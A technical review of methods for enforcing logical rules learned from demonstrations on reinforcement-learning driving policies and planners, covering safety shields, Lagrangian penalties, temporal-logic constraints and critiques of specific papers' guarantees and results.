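# Enforcing learned logical rules on driving policies: methods, guarantees and their limits

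## Learned rules, policy networks and what a guarantee requires

A driving agent is a program that controls a car, on the road or in simulation. Its decisions are made by a neural network, which developers often train by letting it gather experience, and nobody can tell by inspecting the trained network what it will never do. By contrast, anyone can read a logical rule such as "no gap under 20 metres at speed" and check whether a car obeyed it. Researchers can infer such rules from recorded driving instead of writing them by hand, and a rule inferred this way is called a learned constraint. The remaining problems are how to enforce the rule on the network and how to determine how much safety this provides.

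In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (2023), Baert, Leroux and Simoens presented a method that learns logical rules from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of agents that at least mostly follow the rules. They ended by asking how to transfer the learned rules to an autonomous agent and guarantee that it never violates them. They suggested attaching the formulas to the policy network as one possibility. The policy network is the neural network that maps the agent's observation to an action or to a probability for each action.

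The suggestion takes up two sentences of a workshop paper and cites *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), which describes an output layer that forces a network's predictions to satisfy a given formula. But the learned rules describe forbidden *states* (too close, too fast), whereas a policy network outputs *actions*. The suggestion skips the step of working out which actions lead to which states, which is much of the difficulty.

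### A car, a network and a formula

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a car is in the right-hand lane of a motorway, 21 m behind another car, with both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The state is the gap and the two speeds. Once a second, the car chooses whether to accelerate at 3 m/s², hold its speed, brake at 3 m/s², or move into the empty left lane. In this state, the policy network gives probabilities of 0.5 for accelerating, 0.3 for holding, 0.1 for braking and 0.1 for changing lane. These numbers are invented, but the set-up resembles a highway simulation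 in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent changes lane, accelerates, brakes or does nothing, and has to keep a distance of 20 m.

Reinforcement learning sets those probabilities by trial and error. The agent tries actions and collects rewards, here for making progress, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

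where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A penalty for tailgating would push down the 0.5 for accelerating. It would not push it to zero, because the softmax function at the end of most such networks gives every action some positive probability. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point: penalties in training do not guarantee that the agent will avoid unsafe actions, even once it has stopped exploring and simply does what it has learned to do.

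Now the rule. A propositional formula combines statements that are either true or false by means of "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$). For the car it might be

$$F = (\text{gap}<20 \wedge \text{speed}>10)\ \vee\ (\text{speed}>33).$$

$F$ is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), meaning it is an "or" of clauses, each of which is an "and" of statements or, like the last one here, a single statement. $F$ is true in the forbidden states, so each clause describes one forbidden region. Here, one region is tailgating at more than 10 m/s and the other is driving faster than 33 m/s (about 120 km/h). Every propositional formula can be written in DNF. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses the same convention, with "true" meaning a violation, and treats each clause as a separate rule, so clauses can be inspected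 or discarded one at a time.

Before $F$ can be evaluated, some component has to turn camera and radar data into facts such as "gap < 20", a step called grounding. In the example, $F is currently false. If the car accelerates, it covers 26.5 m in the next second while the car ahead covers 25 m, so the gap shrinks to 19.5 m and $F$ becomes true. Holding speed keeps the gap at 21 m, and braking widens it. Accelerating is the only one of the four actions that breaks the rule, and it is also the one the network ranks highest.

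### Soft, probabilistic and hard

People use "guarantee" loosely in this field. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) separates three levels of safety, and the division has stuck.

A soft constraint is a rule whose violation carries a penalty in training but remains possible. The usual formal version is constrained reinforcement learning. The agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever $F$ is true, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi)$ stays below a budget $\alpha$. The budget limits an average, so a policy that crashes once in a great many journeys can still meet it. The advantage, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is that the method needs no model of the car or the traffic, since the agent learns what is risky from experience. However, the agent has to get into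 dangerous situations to learn this, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on a road.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proven bound on the chance of a violation, given a stated model. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, write it as

$$\Pr(\text{the agent ever reaches a bad state})\le \nu,$$

with $\nu$ the risk the designer will accept. This is harder to achieve than it looks, because the bound covers a whole journey while a safety filter judges one action at a time. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a risky action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1, a safe alternative always exists, and the permitted risk over four steps is 0.1. Taking the risky action once is fine. At every step, a filter that assumes the agent will behave from then on can therefore allow it. An agent that takes it four times running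 ends up in a bad state with probability $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%. Heck and colleagues show that a common family of probabilistic filters fails in just this way, and they prove that no filter can both keep the bound in general and leave every already-safe policy alone.

The probability of a violation also grows with driving time. If a car has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation in each second of driving, a violation is more likely than not after roughly 190 hours. Many probabilistic guarantees therefore specify a finite horizon, and a probability quoted without one is not very informative.

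A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs as long as the stated assumptions hold. *Safe Learning in Robotics* treats it as the limiting case of a probabilistic constraint, with the required probability of satisfaction set to 1. The proof usually relies on a safety function $\text{safe}(s,a)$, which is 1 if a verifier has shown action $a$ to be safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The verifier computes the reachable set, which contains all states the car could be in afterwards, given bounds on how it and the other vehicles move. It returns 1 only if every state in that set is permitted and offers at least one safe action. Krasowski and colleagues get their guarantee by proving by induction that a car that starts in a state with a safe action, and takes only safe actions, always has another safe action to take.

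The second half of that test is necessary because a check that looks only one step ahead can let the car enter a state from which it cannot obey the rule. Suppose the car can only choose its acceleration, anywhere from −3 to +3 m/s², and the car ahead keeps a constant speed of 25 m/s. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second brings the car to 27 m/s and leaves a gap of exactly 20 m, which $F$ permits. Even with full braking, the gap then shrinks to 19.5 m over the next second, which breaks the rule.

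According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints require accurate models, an optimisation problem that has a solution, and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. The review recommends combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter at execution.

### Replacement, projection and masking

A shield is a component that blocks, replaces or reweights a policy's actions according to a safety specification. Krasowski and colleagues classify hard shields by how they change the action.

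Replacement lets the network choose and swaps out a bad choice:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = a \ \text{ if } \ \text{safe}(s,a)=1, \ \text{ otherwise } \ \psi(s).$$

The function $\psi$ supplies a substitute action, either a random draw from the safe actions or a fixed fallback. In the motorway example, the network outputs acceleration and the shield replaces that action with braking.

Projection also acts after the network has chosen, but it looks for the safe action nearest to the original:

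$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{safe}(s,\hat a)=1.$$

If the network asks for 3 m/s², the car gets just under 1.7, the largest acceleration that still lets it keep the 20 m gap at the next two checks. This suits steering angles and accelerations, where "nearest" has an obvious meaning. With a short list of separate manoeuvres it may have none. (Is changing lane closer to accelerating than braking is?)

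Masking comes before the choice. An action mask gives the forbidden actions probability zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\text{safe}(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\text{safe}(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

The probability of accelerating drops from 0.5 to 0, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum, 0.5, turns 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 into 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The network's relative preferences among the permitted actions stay the same.

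Projection, replacement and masking all yield the same hard guarantee when they have the same safety function, the same assumptions and a safe fallback action, but they affect learning differently. Projection concentrates probability on the edge of the safe set, so the agent spends a disproportionate share of its training time there. Replacement with a fixed fallback makes that one action far more frequent. Masking avoids both effects, but the verifier must find a reasonably large set of safe actions at every step, whereas a replacement shield can work by checking one proposed action and keeping one fallback ready. Könighofer and colleagues warn that when a shield overwrites the network's choice, training should credit the reward to the action the car actually took. Otherwise, the network attributes the consequences of that action to the one it proposed.

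### From "the formula never comes out true" to "the car is safe"

Even if a team learns a formula, builds a mask from it, and proves that the mask works, the car is safe only if five further conditions all hold at once. This list is this reference's own analysis, drawn from limits that researchers mostly discuss one at a time.

1. **Correct rule.** The formula has to forbid what is actually dangerous. A formula learned from demonstrations reflects the situations in the recordings, and Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, his doctoral dissertation, concedes that strict rules are uncommon in the real world: an ambulance on an emergency call may run a red light. *LSRE* (2025), which concerns risk detection in driving, makes a similar point about obeying a police officer over a traffic light, which resists full translation into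 logical templates. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, have since built something close to the 2023 proposal, with a rule mined from driving logs that vetoes a driving policy's actions, and they state outright that their guarantees are relative to the mined rule. *Failure:* a car that learned its minimum gap on dry roads keeps exactly that gap on ice and slides into the car ahead.

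2. **Correct grounding.** The facts that go into the formula have to match the road. Baert calls this step a "critical bottleneck" for logic-based methods, since constructing the function that turns observations into true-or-false statements often takes hand-made features or structured data. A proof about $F$ takes those statements as given. *Failure:* spray hides the car ahead, the radar reports a gap of 80 m where the true gap is 15, and the formula permits full acceleration.

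3. **Sound prediction of an action's effects.** This is the step from states to actions that the 2023 suggestion skips. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, which means that it covers everything the real system might do, including what the designers are unsure about. A single best guess about the traffic does not meet that standard, however accurate it is on average. *Failure:* the model assumes that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², and the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead.

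4. **Exact enforcement.** The restriction must apply to every action that reaches the wheels, without exceptions or trade-offs. The *EvoPlan* shield shows how easily a sensible engineering choice loosens this: it vetoes an action only if the predicted path breaks the rule and a vehicle or pedestrian is also close, so running a red light at an empty junction would not trigger it. *Failure:* the mask removes "accelerate" from the network's options, but a comfort controller further down the line smooths the commands and carries on the previous second's acceleration.

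5. **At least one permitted action at all times.** If every action is forbidden, the sum under the fraction in the masking formula is zero and the masked policy does not exist. Projection has no solution in that case, and replacement has nothing safe to substitute. Könighofer and colleagues note that it is formally impossible to compute a shield where no safe action exists, and that the practical way out is to lower the safety requirement. *Failure:* another driver cuts in 12 m ahead while a lorry fills the left lane, and braking, holding speed and changing lane all lead to forbidden states.

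Attaching a formula to the output of a policy network, as the 2023 paper suggested, directly addresses exact enforcement but does not by itself address the other four.

Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. The obvious remedy for a doubtful rule is to make it stricter, and some learning methods do so by default. Baert writes that his decision-tree method treats any behaviour unlike the demonstrations as invalid. If a prediction is doubtful, the obvious remedy is to assume wider bounds on what other drivers might do. Both remedies shrink the set of permitted actions and, taken far enough, leave the car with none. This is most likely in unusual traffic, where there are the fewest demonstrations and the bounds are widest.

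## Rules learned from demonstrations and used as a training penalty

In 2023, Baert and colleagues learned rules from a small navigation experiment and hoped to attach them to a policy network. In the experiment, an agent crosses a plane from the bottom left corner to the top right in as few steps as possible while avoiding a forbidden region. The researchers wanted to recover this region from recordings of agents that avoid it. Such recordings contain hardly any forbidden states, but many methods for learning rules need examples of both allowed and forbidden states.

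They got the missing examples by using reinforcement learning to train another agent, with the same goal, in a simulator without the rule. This agent goes straight through the forbidden region. The researchers also trained a variational autoencoder (a neural network that encodes its input and then tries to reconstruct it) on the demonstrators' states alone, so it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the agent's route passes through a state that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, the state is worth visiting but the demonstrators stay away, so the researchers infer that a rule kept them out. Without the unconstrained agent, they could not tell a forbidden state from one that nobody had a reason to visit.

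A three-layer network turns these labelled states into a formula. The first layer learns ten statements, each a straight line that divides the plane into a true side and a false side. The next combines them into up to 25 weighted "ands", and the last joins those with a weighted "or" into a number between 0 and 1 for "forbidden". Gradient descent can train the whole thing, and afterwards a person can read the weights as a DNF formula. The result was

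$$x<10.9\ \wedge\ y>7.6.$$

Its overlap with the true region was 0.86, measured as the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

The team then let some of the demonstrators ignore the rule. With 10% of them breaking it, the formula became $x<11 \wedge y>6.2$ and the overlap fell to 0.81. With 20% it was $x<10 \wedge y>4.4$ and 0.67, and with 30% it was $x<10 \wedge y>13.8$ and 0.40. Baert and colleagues conclude that the method copes with up to 20% of violators, which seems generous for an overlap of two thirds. The direction of the error matters more than its size. Up to 20%, the forbidden region grows, which only restricts the agent more than necessary. At 30%, the lower edge rises so far that the agent may enter the band between 7.6 and 13.8, which the formula learned from clean data had forbidden. A developer who does not know how many recorded drivers broke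 the rule cannot tell from the formula which kind of error it contains.

The experiment ended with the formula, and nobody trained an agent to obey it. That came later the same year.

### From motorway recordings to a formula

In their motorway study, Baert and colleagues dropped the simulator and the unconstrained agent from the rule-learning step and worked from the demonstrations alone. They used a one-class decision tree, which learns what normal data looks like and treats everything else as abnormal.

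The tree starts with a box that encloses every recorded value of every feature, such as speed or gap. For each feature, the algorithm estimates the density of the recorded values, cuts the box into intervals around the density peaks, and scores the cut. It keeps the cut with the best score and repeats the procedure inside each new box. The final set of boxes contains the demonstrations.

The formula describes everything outside the boxes. At each node of the tree, a state is forbidden if it lies outside all the intervals, or if it lies inside one and breaks a rule further down that branch. (The recursion printed in the paper joins the intervals with "or", so that lying outside any one of them counts as a violation. Taken literally, it forbids nearly everything as soon as a node has two children. The paper's worked example uses the sensible version.)

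In that example, an agent starts at (0.1, 0.1) and has to reach (0.9, 0.9). The demonstrators go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side, around a forbidden block. The tree finds two boxes:

$$S=\big([0.1,0.7]\times[0.1,0.3]\big)\ \cup\ \big([0.7,0.9]\times[0.1,0.9]\big).$$

The formula for the outside of $S$ has six clauses, most of which rule out places where no sensible agent would go anyway. To prune these, the researchers count how often an agent violates each clause while they train it on the formula, then discard the clauses with a low ratio of violations to checks. Only $0.1<x<0.7 \wedge y>0.3$ remains, which describes the block. The reasoning is similar to that in the navigation study. If a reward-seeking agent keeps going somewhere the demonstrators never went, a real prohibition probably kept them away.

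### The price of a violation

Baert and colleagues train the agent by constrained reinforcement learning, with a cost of 1 whenever the learned formula is true. The agent incurs this cost only after it reaches a forbidden state, so the method doesn't require predicting which actions lead there. The penalty doesn't remove any actions, so the agent always has one available.

How large should the penalty be? The Lagrangian method lets training set it, by turning the constrained problem into a game between the policy and a number $\lambda$:

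$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-\alpha\big).$$

With reward $J$, cost $J_C$ and budget $\alpha$ as before, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier between updates of the policy:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the cost measured in recent runs and $\eta$ a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation. If accelerating earns the motorway car 2 more units of reward than holding its speed and brings on one violation, the network will learn to accelerate while the price is below 2 and to hold once it is above. Baert and colleagues combined this scheme with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm that limits how far one update can shift the action probabilities.

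A fixed penalty would be simpler, but it transfers badly to new tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, shown here with round numbers. A route through a forbidden state earns 10 and the detour earns 9, so a penalty of 1.5 makes the agent take the detour. In a new task where the detour earns only 8, the forbidden route still earns 8.5 after the penalty, and the agent takes it. Learning a new multiplier for each task avoids this problem but requires retraining.

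Adjusting the penalty multiplier during training causes oscillation. When violations exceed the budget, the multiplier rises and the policy becomes cautious; the multiplier then falls and the violations return. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and damps the oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with a network that learns one for each state. Both methods change how training reaches the constraint, but the policy can still choose a forbidden action.

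Even perfect training would only keep the average cost within the budget. Take a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 1. A car that tailgates at every step of a long journey runs up a discounted cost of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t=100.$$

If it does this on one journey in a hundred and drives perfectly on the other 99, its expected cost is exactly 1, so it meets the budget. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because a violation that costs 1 at the first step costs only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, at step 500. A car could therefore tailgate once late in *every* journey and use very little of the budget.

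A budget of zero would in principle rule out violations, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint in essentially this way. In training, however, no policy can push the measured cost below zero, so the update above can only raise $\lambda$ or leave it unchanged. A network that gives every action some positive probability also cannot bring the average cost to exactly zero as long as some sequence of actions leads to a violation.

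### What the trained agents did

Baert and colleagues ran their first tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A simple robot ("Point") or a two-wheeled one ("Car") must drive to a goal or push a box there while avoiding hazard zones. The features are the robot's velocity and acceleration and 16 distance readings. The researchers knew the true rule and used it to train an expert with PPO-Lagrangian. They then recorded the expert's behaviour, learned a formula from the recordings, and trained a new agent on the formula. They also tested formulas learned from one task or robot on another.

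| Formula learned on | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: true cost | PointPush: reward | PointPush: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 13.9 | 27.9 | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| PointPush | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| CarGoal | 12.2 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 50.3 |
| CarPush | 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 25.7 |

Learned formulas transfer fairly well to a different robot but poorly to a different task, evidently because they capture much about the task demonstrated. On PointPush, training with the formula from the goal task gives a true cost of 54.5, about twice the 26.2 obtained with the task's own formula. On PointGoal, the formula from the pushing task cuts the cost to 4.5 but also cuts the reward from 13.9 to 0.5, so the robot avoids the hazards mainly by failing to do its task.

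A robot trained on PointGoal with the formula learned from PointGoal still has a true cost of 27.9. The formula is not the only cause, because the researchers report that their agents came close to both the reward and the cost of the expert, which had trained on the true rule with the same algorithm. A better formula would therefore not have brought the cost near zero. The expert must also have been entering hazards in the demonstrations that were meant to show how to avoid them. The published PointGoal formula is consistent with this, since one of its clauses forbids only distance readings above 1.0, on a scale where 1 already means that the robot is in a hazard.

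The driving test used highD, a dataset of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. The team converted it into simulated scenarios with two or three lanes in each direction and trained agents on a set of 52 scenarios and on the full set of 3,000. They compared the rule-trained agent with a plain reinforcement-learning agent and with one whose hand-designed reward penalises collisions and leaving the road. The true rules behind the recorded driving are unknown, so they counted collisions and departures from the road instead of rule violations.

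Baert and colleagues report that the rule-trained agent collided less, left the road less often and earned more reward than both of the others. They published these results as training curves, with no collision or off-road rates in the text. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the rule-trained agent has both a learned rule and a penalty that adapts during training, while the hand-designed reward is fixed. The study has no agent with an adaptive penalty on a simple hand-written rule, such as a 20 m gap, to show how much the learning contributed.

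### Reading the motorway formula

The great attraction of the method is that anyone can read what it learned. The published highD formula, after pruning, begins with eight short clauses. Written as what they permit, with speeds in metres per second and distances in metres (the units the values imply), they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
&20.67\le v_x\le 47.47, \qquad -0.95\le v_y\le 0.96,\\
&\text{gap ahead}\ge 18.83, \qquad \text{gap behind}\ge 18.83,\\
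&\text{distance to left edge}\ge 4.42, \qquad \text{distance to right edge}\ge 2.02.
\end{aligned}$$

The speed range runs from about 74 to 171 km/h. The upper limit is at least a sensible kind of rule. The lower limit makes sense in free-flowing traffic, but strictly enforcing it in a traffic jam would forbid the car from slowing down with the other cars. At the sideways speed ($v_y$) limit of 0.96 m/s, a car needs about four seconds to cross a 3.75 m lane. This fits an ordinary lane change well but rules out swerving around an obstacle.

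The gap of 18.83 m applies only within the car's own lane and is the same at 75 km/h as at 170 km/h, whereas the legal safe distance depends on speed. It also applies to the vehicle behind, which the car does not control. If that vehicle closes to 15 m, the car violates the rule and must speed up or change lanes to comply again.

The longer clauses that follow depend on the lane and are much harder to defend. One applies when the car is between 4.65 and 7.38 m from the right edge and has a follower between 18.83 and 328.76 m back in its own lane. It forbids any vehicle less than 236.11 m behind in the next lane to the left. This is unlike any traffic rule and appears to be a record of where other cars happened to be. Other clauses are more plausible, such as one that raises the minimum gap ahead in the right-hand lane to 29.48 m in certain conditions.

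The last clause forbids a car with plenty of empty road behind it from staying in the right-hand lane when the left lane is empty, that is, when the nearest vehicle ahead in the left lane is more than 344.91 m away and the nearest one behind is more than 325.83 m away. Baert and colleagues call the clause debatable because it makes the agent prefer the left or middle lane. German law requires drivers to keep right.

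Pruning did not remove this clause because it kept every clause that the agent broke at least about once in a thousand checks. An agent that tends to drive in an empty right-hand lane breaks this one constantly, and the test treats those violations as evidence that the prohibition is real. The test cannot distinguish behavior the demonstrators avoided from situations they were seldom in. It can also make the opposite error and remove a clause about a rare danger because the agent never encountered that danger in training.

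### Many rules fit the same driving

A better tree would not fully solve this, because the problem lies in the data. Inferring the constraints that demonstrators obey is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It usually alternates between training an agent under the current constraints and adding constraints where the agent goes but the demonstrators do not, until the agent's behaviour matches theirs. Liu and colleagues describe the task as ill-posed, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. For example, if no recorded car drove below 20.67 m/s, that may be because drivers must not go slower on a motorway, or because the drones never filmed a traffic jam.

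Researchers therefore have to add a preference of their own. A common one favours the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the most. In a version that Liu and colleagues describe, the method chooses the constraint set

$$C^*=\arg\max_C\ \log p(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ rules out})-\beta|C|,$$

on condition that $C$ rules out none of the demonstrations. Here $p$ is the probability that an unconstrained, reward-seeking agent would produce those trajectories, $|C|$ is the number of prohibitions and $\beta$ sets how heavily their number counts. A prohibition earns its place only if it blocks something tempting. The one-class tree starts from the other end: it forbids everything unfamiliar and relies on pruning to relax the result. The depth of the tree matters too, since deeper trees give stricter formulas, with less cost and less reward.

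These preferences choose a rule, but they don't show that it is the true one. More recent work has made evidence for the true rule easier to get. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a local model of the system's motion from the demonstrations and use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. If skilled demonstrators passed up that reward, the generated behaviour probably broke a rule. The navigation study relied on the same logic, but it had to run an unconstrained agent in a simulator. The newer method still assumes near-optimal demonstrators and, in its main form, a known reward. When the kind of constraint is unknown, it produces a neural network instead of a readable formula.

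### Why the convexity argument fails

Baert and colleagues argue that staying inside the learned region makes a policy safe. They take this argument from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), but the theorem proved in that paper is about something else.

Lindner and colleagues describe each demonstrator's policy $\pi_i$ by a single vector $f(\pi_i)$, the expected discounted total of its features over a whole journey. They assume that every true cost is a weighted sum of the features, so that $J_j(\pi)=w_j\cdot f(\pi)$, and that every demonstrator keeps this cost within a limit $\xi_j$. Now take any policy whose vector is a weighted average of the demonstrators' vectors, with non-negative weights $\mu_i$ that add up to 1. Then

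$$J_j(\pi)=\sum_i \mu_i\, w_j\cdot f(\pi_i)\ \le\ \sum_i \mu_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

The new policy also keeps within the limits, even though the weights $w_j$ and the limits are unknown. The proof depends on the weighted averages forming a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The motorway paper applies the idea to the tree's boxes, but it wrongly claims that the union of the boxes is convex because each box is convex and unions preserve convexity. Intersections preserve convexity, but unions do not, as the paper's own example shows. The points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) both lie in the safe set $S$, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.6), lies in neither box. It falls within $0.1<x<0.7 \wedge y>0.3$, the only clause kept after pruning, so the straight line between two safe points runs through the forbidden block. Filling in the set to make it convex would permit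 the agent to drive into the obstacle.

Even if the set were convex, the theorem would not apply, because it is about averages over a journey while the formula is about single moments. A car can meet either kind of requirement without meeting the other. Suppose the demonstrators keep an average gap of 40 m but briefly drop to 19 m when somebody merges. A car that stays 19 m behind the vehicle in front for the whole journey always satisfies a rule requiring a minimum gap of 19 m, but its average gap is far below the demonstrators' average. A car that spends half its time at 10 m and half at 70 m matches their average but breaks the rule half the time.

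The theorem still holds in its own setting. In experiments by Lindner and colleagues at a simulated four-way junction, the policies their method found stayed within the true limits, even when the team learned the constraints from left and right turns and then rewarded the car for going straight. When the search found no policy inside the safe set, the car waited before the junction. The team also proves that the safe set is as large as it can be, because for any policy outside it, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. Because of this ambiguity, a designer who wants a guarantee from demonstrations alone has to stay within mixtures of what the demonstrators did.

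The Ghent team departed from this for a practical reason. A weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ cannot describe an L-shaped region, and the usual workaround, giving every state-action pair its own feature, is impractical for motorway driving. The tree handles such regions easily, but the proof does not apply to it.

### Temporal rules in the penalty

A propositional formula describes a single moment, so it cannot express "stop at the red light *until* it turns green". Baert and colleagues named temporal logic, which can express such rules, as future work in 2023. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same penalty scheme to temporal rules, but the rules are hand-written rather than learned from driving.

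Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators such as "always" ($G$), "eventually" ($F$) and "until" ($U$) to the ordinary logical connectives. The formula $G\,\neg\text{collision}\wedge F\,\text{destination}$ means that the car never collides and eventually reaches its destination. Software compiles each rule into an automaton, a small state machine that runs alongside the simulation and tracks what has happened so far. When the car's behaviour triggers a violating transition, the automaton outputs a cost, with a weight the designers chose for that rule. The policy network receives the automaton's state as an extra input, and the multipliers work as before.

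Hand-written rules can be wrong. The paper gives $G(\text{intersection}\rightarrow F\,\text{green})$ as an example of a driving rule, which means that whenever the car enters a junction, a green light eventually follows. A car that runs a red light still satisfies this formula if the light later turns green.

Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem, but it places almost no limit on violations, so it is not a safety guarantee. It bounds how far training remains, on average, from a stationary point, where small updates no longer improve the trade-off between reward and cost. Part of the bound never shrinks, however long training runs, and that part grows with $U_{\max}$, the largest gap between cost and budget that any policy could have.

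The results below are from the driving simulator CARLA, with three random seeds per method. The two LTL agents have different cost limits.

| Method | Collision rate | Collisions counted | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 8.0 | 0.013 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 103.0 | 0.077 |
| PPO with LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 154.3 | 0.077 |
| PPO with LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 10.0 | 0.236 |

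The main result is a collision rate 45% lower than plain PPO's (0.143 against 0.262), but this is weak evidence given three seeds and spreads of this size. The same agent had a collision count of 154.3, against 8.0 for plain PPO, and the paper does not explain why the two measures disagree. Its average cost was 0.25, more than ten times the limit of 0.02 if both figures are on the same scale, so the penalty may have failed to keep even the average cost within its limit. The masking baseline did worst, with a collision rate of 0.408, but it was a hand-made filter that brakes hard at the last moment, so its result is little evidence about masks built from a verified safety function.

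A car that barely moves can also have a low collision rate. When the researchers removed the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, lower than that of the LTL agent with the looser limit, but the car completed less than 1% of its route. In the other test environment, where a robot crosses coloured zones in a prescribed order, plain PPO hit the walls in 3.7% of cases and the LTL agents in 4.3% and 4.7%. The temporal rules did help with progress on the road, where the agent with the looser limit completed 23.6% of its route, more than any baseline. A variant that penalised only collisions, with no temporal logic, averaged 26.9%, though its results varied greatly between seeds.

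## Learned rules inside trajectory planners: DRIVE and FLoRA

A policy network trained with a penalty can still choose a forbidden action. Another option is to put the learned rule in a planner, a program that works out a trajectory (the car's position and speed at each moment of the next few seconds) before the car follows it. The planner already predicts where each trajectory leads, so it can apply a rule about forbidden states directly.

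In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) tested a planner with a learned constraint on NGSIM, a set of vehicle tracks from cameras above an American highway. The planner generates 91 candidate trajectories from 7 lateral positions and 13 speeds, discards those the constraint forbids, and picks the best of the rest by a simple measure of comfort and speed. They learned the constraint by running the planner repeatedly and marking as forbidden any trajectory it chose that looked unlike human driving. They then checked the plans for collisions and departures from the road, which the constraint does not define. The car collided in 0.5% of cases and left the road in 0.3%, and in 1.6% the constraint ruled out all 91 candidates. They tested one plan at a time, with the other vehicles moving as recorded.

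DRIVE and FLoRA, both from 2025, apply learned rules to trajectory planning. DRIVE computes a trajectory under a learned constraint, and FLoRA uses learned rules to rank trajectories that another program proposes.

### A learned constraint in a convex planner

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learn which transitions from one state to the next are typical of human drivers. They use an exponential-family model, in which the probability of a transition falls exponentially with a cost $\phi_\theta\ge 0$:

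$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=\frac{\exp(-\phi_\theta(s_t,s_{t+1}))}{Z_\theta(s_t)}.$$

The cost $\phi_\theta$ should be near zero for a slight change of speed and high for a lurch towards the kerb. The learned rule is $\phi_\theta\le\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.05. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the probability of the recorded transitions.

The denominator $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the model can make the recorded transitions more probable only by making others less probable. Geng and colleagues treat this term as a constant in their training objective. As written, that objective is highest when $\phi_\theta$ is zero everywhere, and the rule then forbids nothing. Their figures show forbidden zones lining up with real obstacles after 24 rounds of training, so the trained model presumably avoids this, but how it does so is not clear from the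 published formula.

The planner then minimises a cost, such as travel time or jerk, subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&v_t=\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t},\qquad a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t},\\
&\|v_t\|\le 13.9,\quad \|a_t\|\le 5,\quad \|x_t-x_t^{\text{front}}\|\ge 10,\quad \phi_\theta(s_t,s_{t+1})\le 0.05.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line describes the car's motion. The second limits its speed to 50 km/h and its acceleration to 5 m/s², keeps it 10 m from the car in front, and imposes the learned rule. If the cost and the set of permitted trajectories are both convex, a solver can reliably find the best solution or show that none exists.

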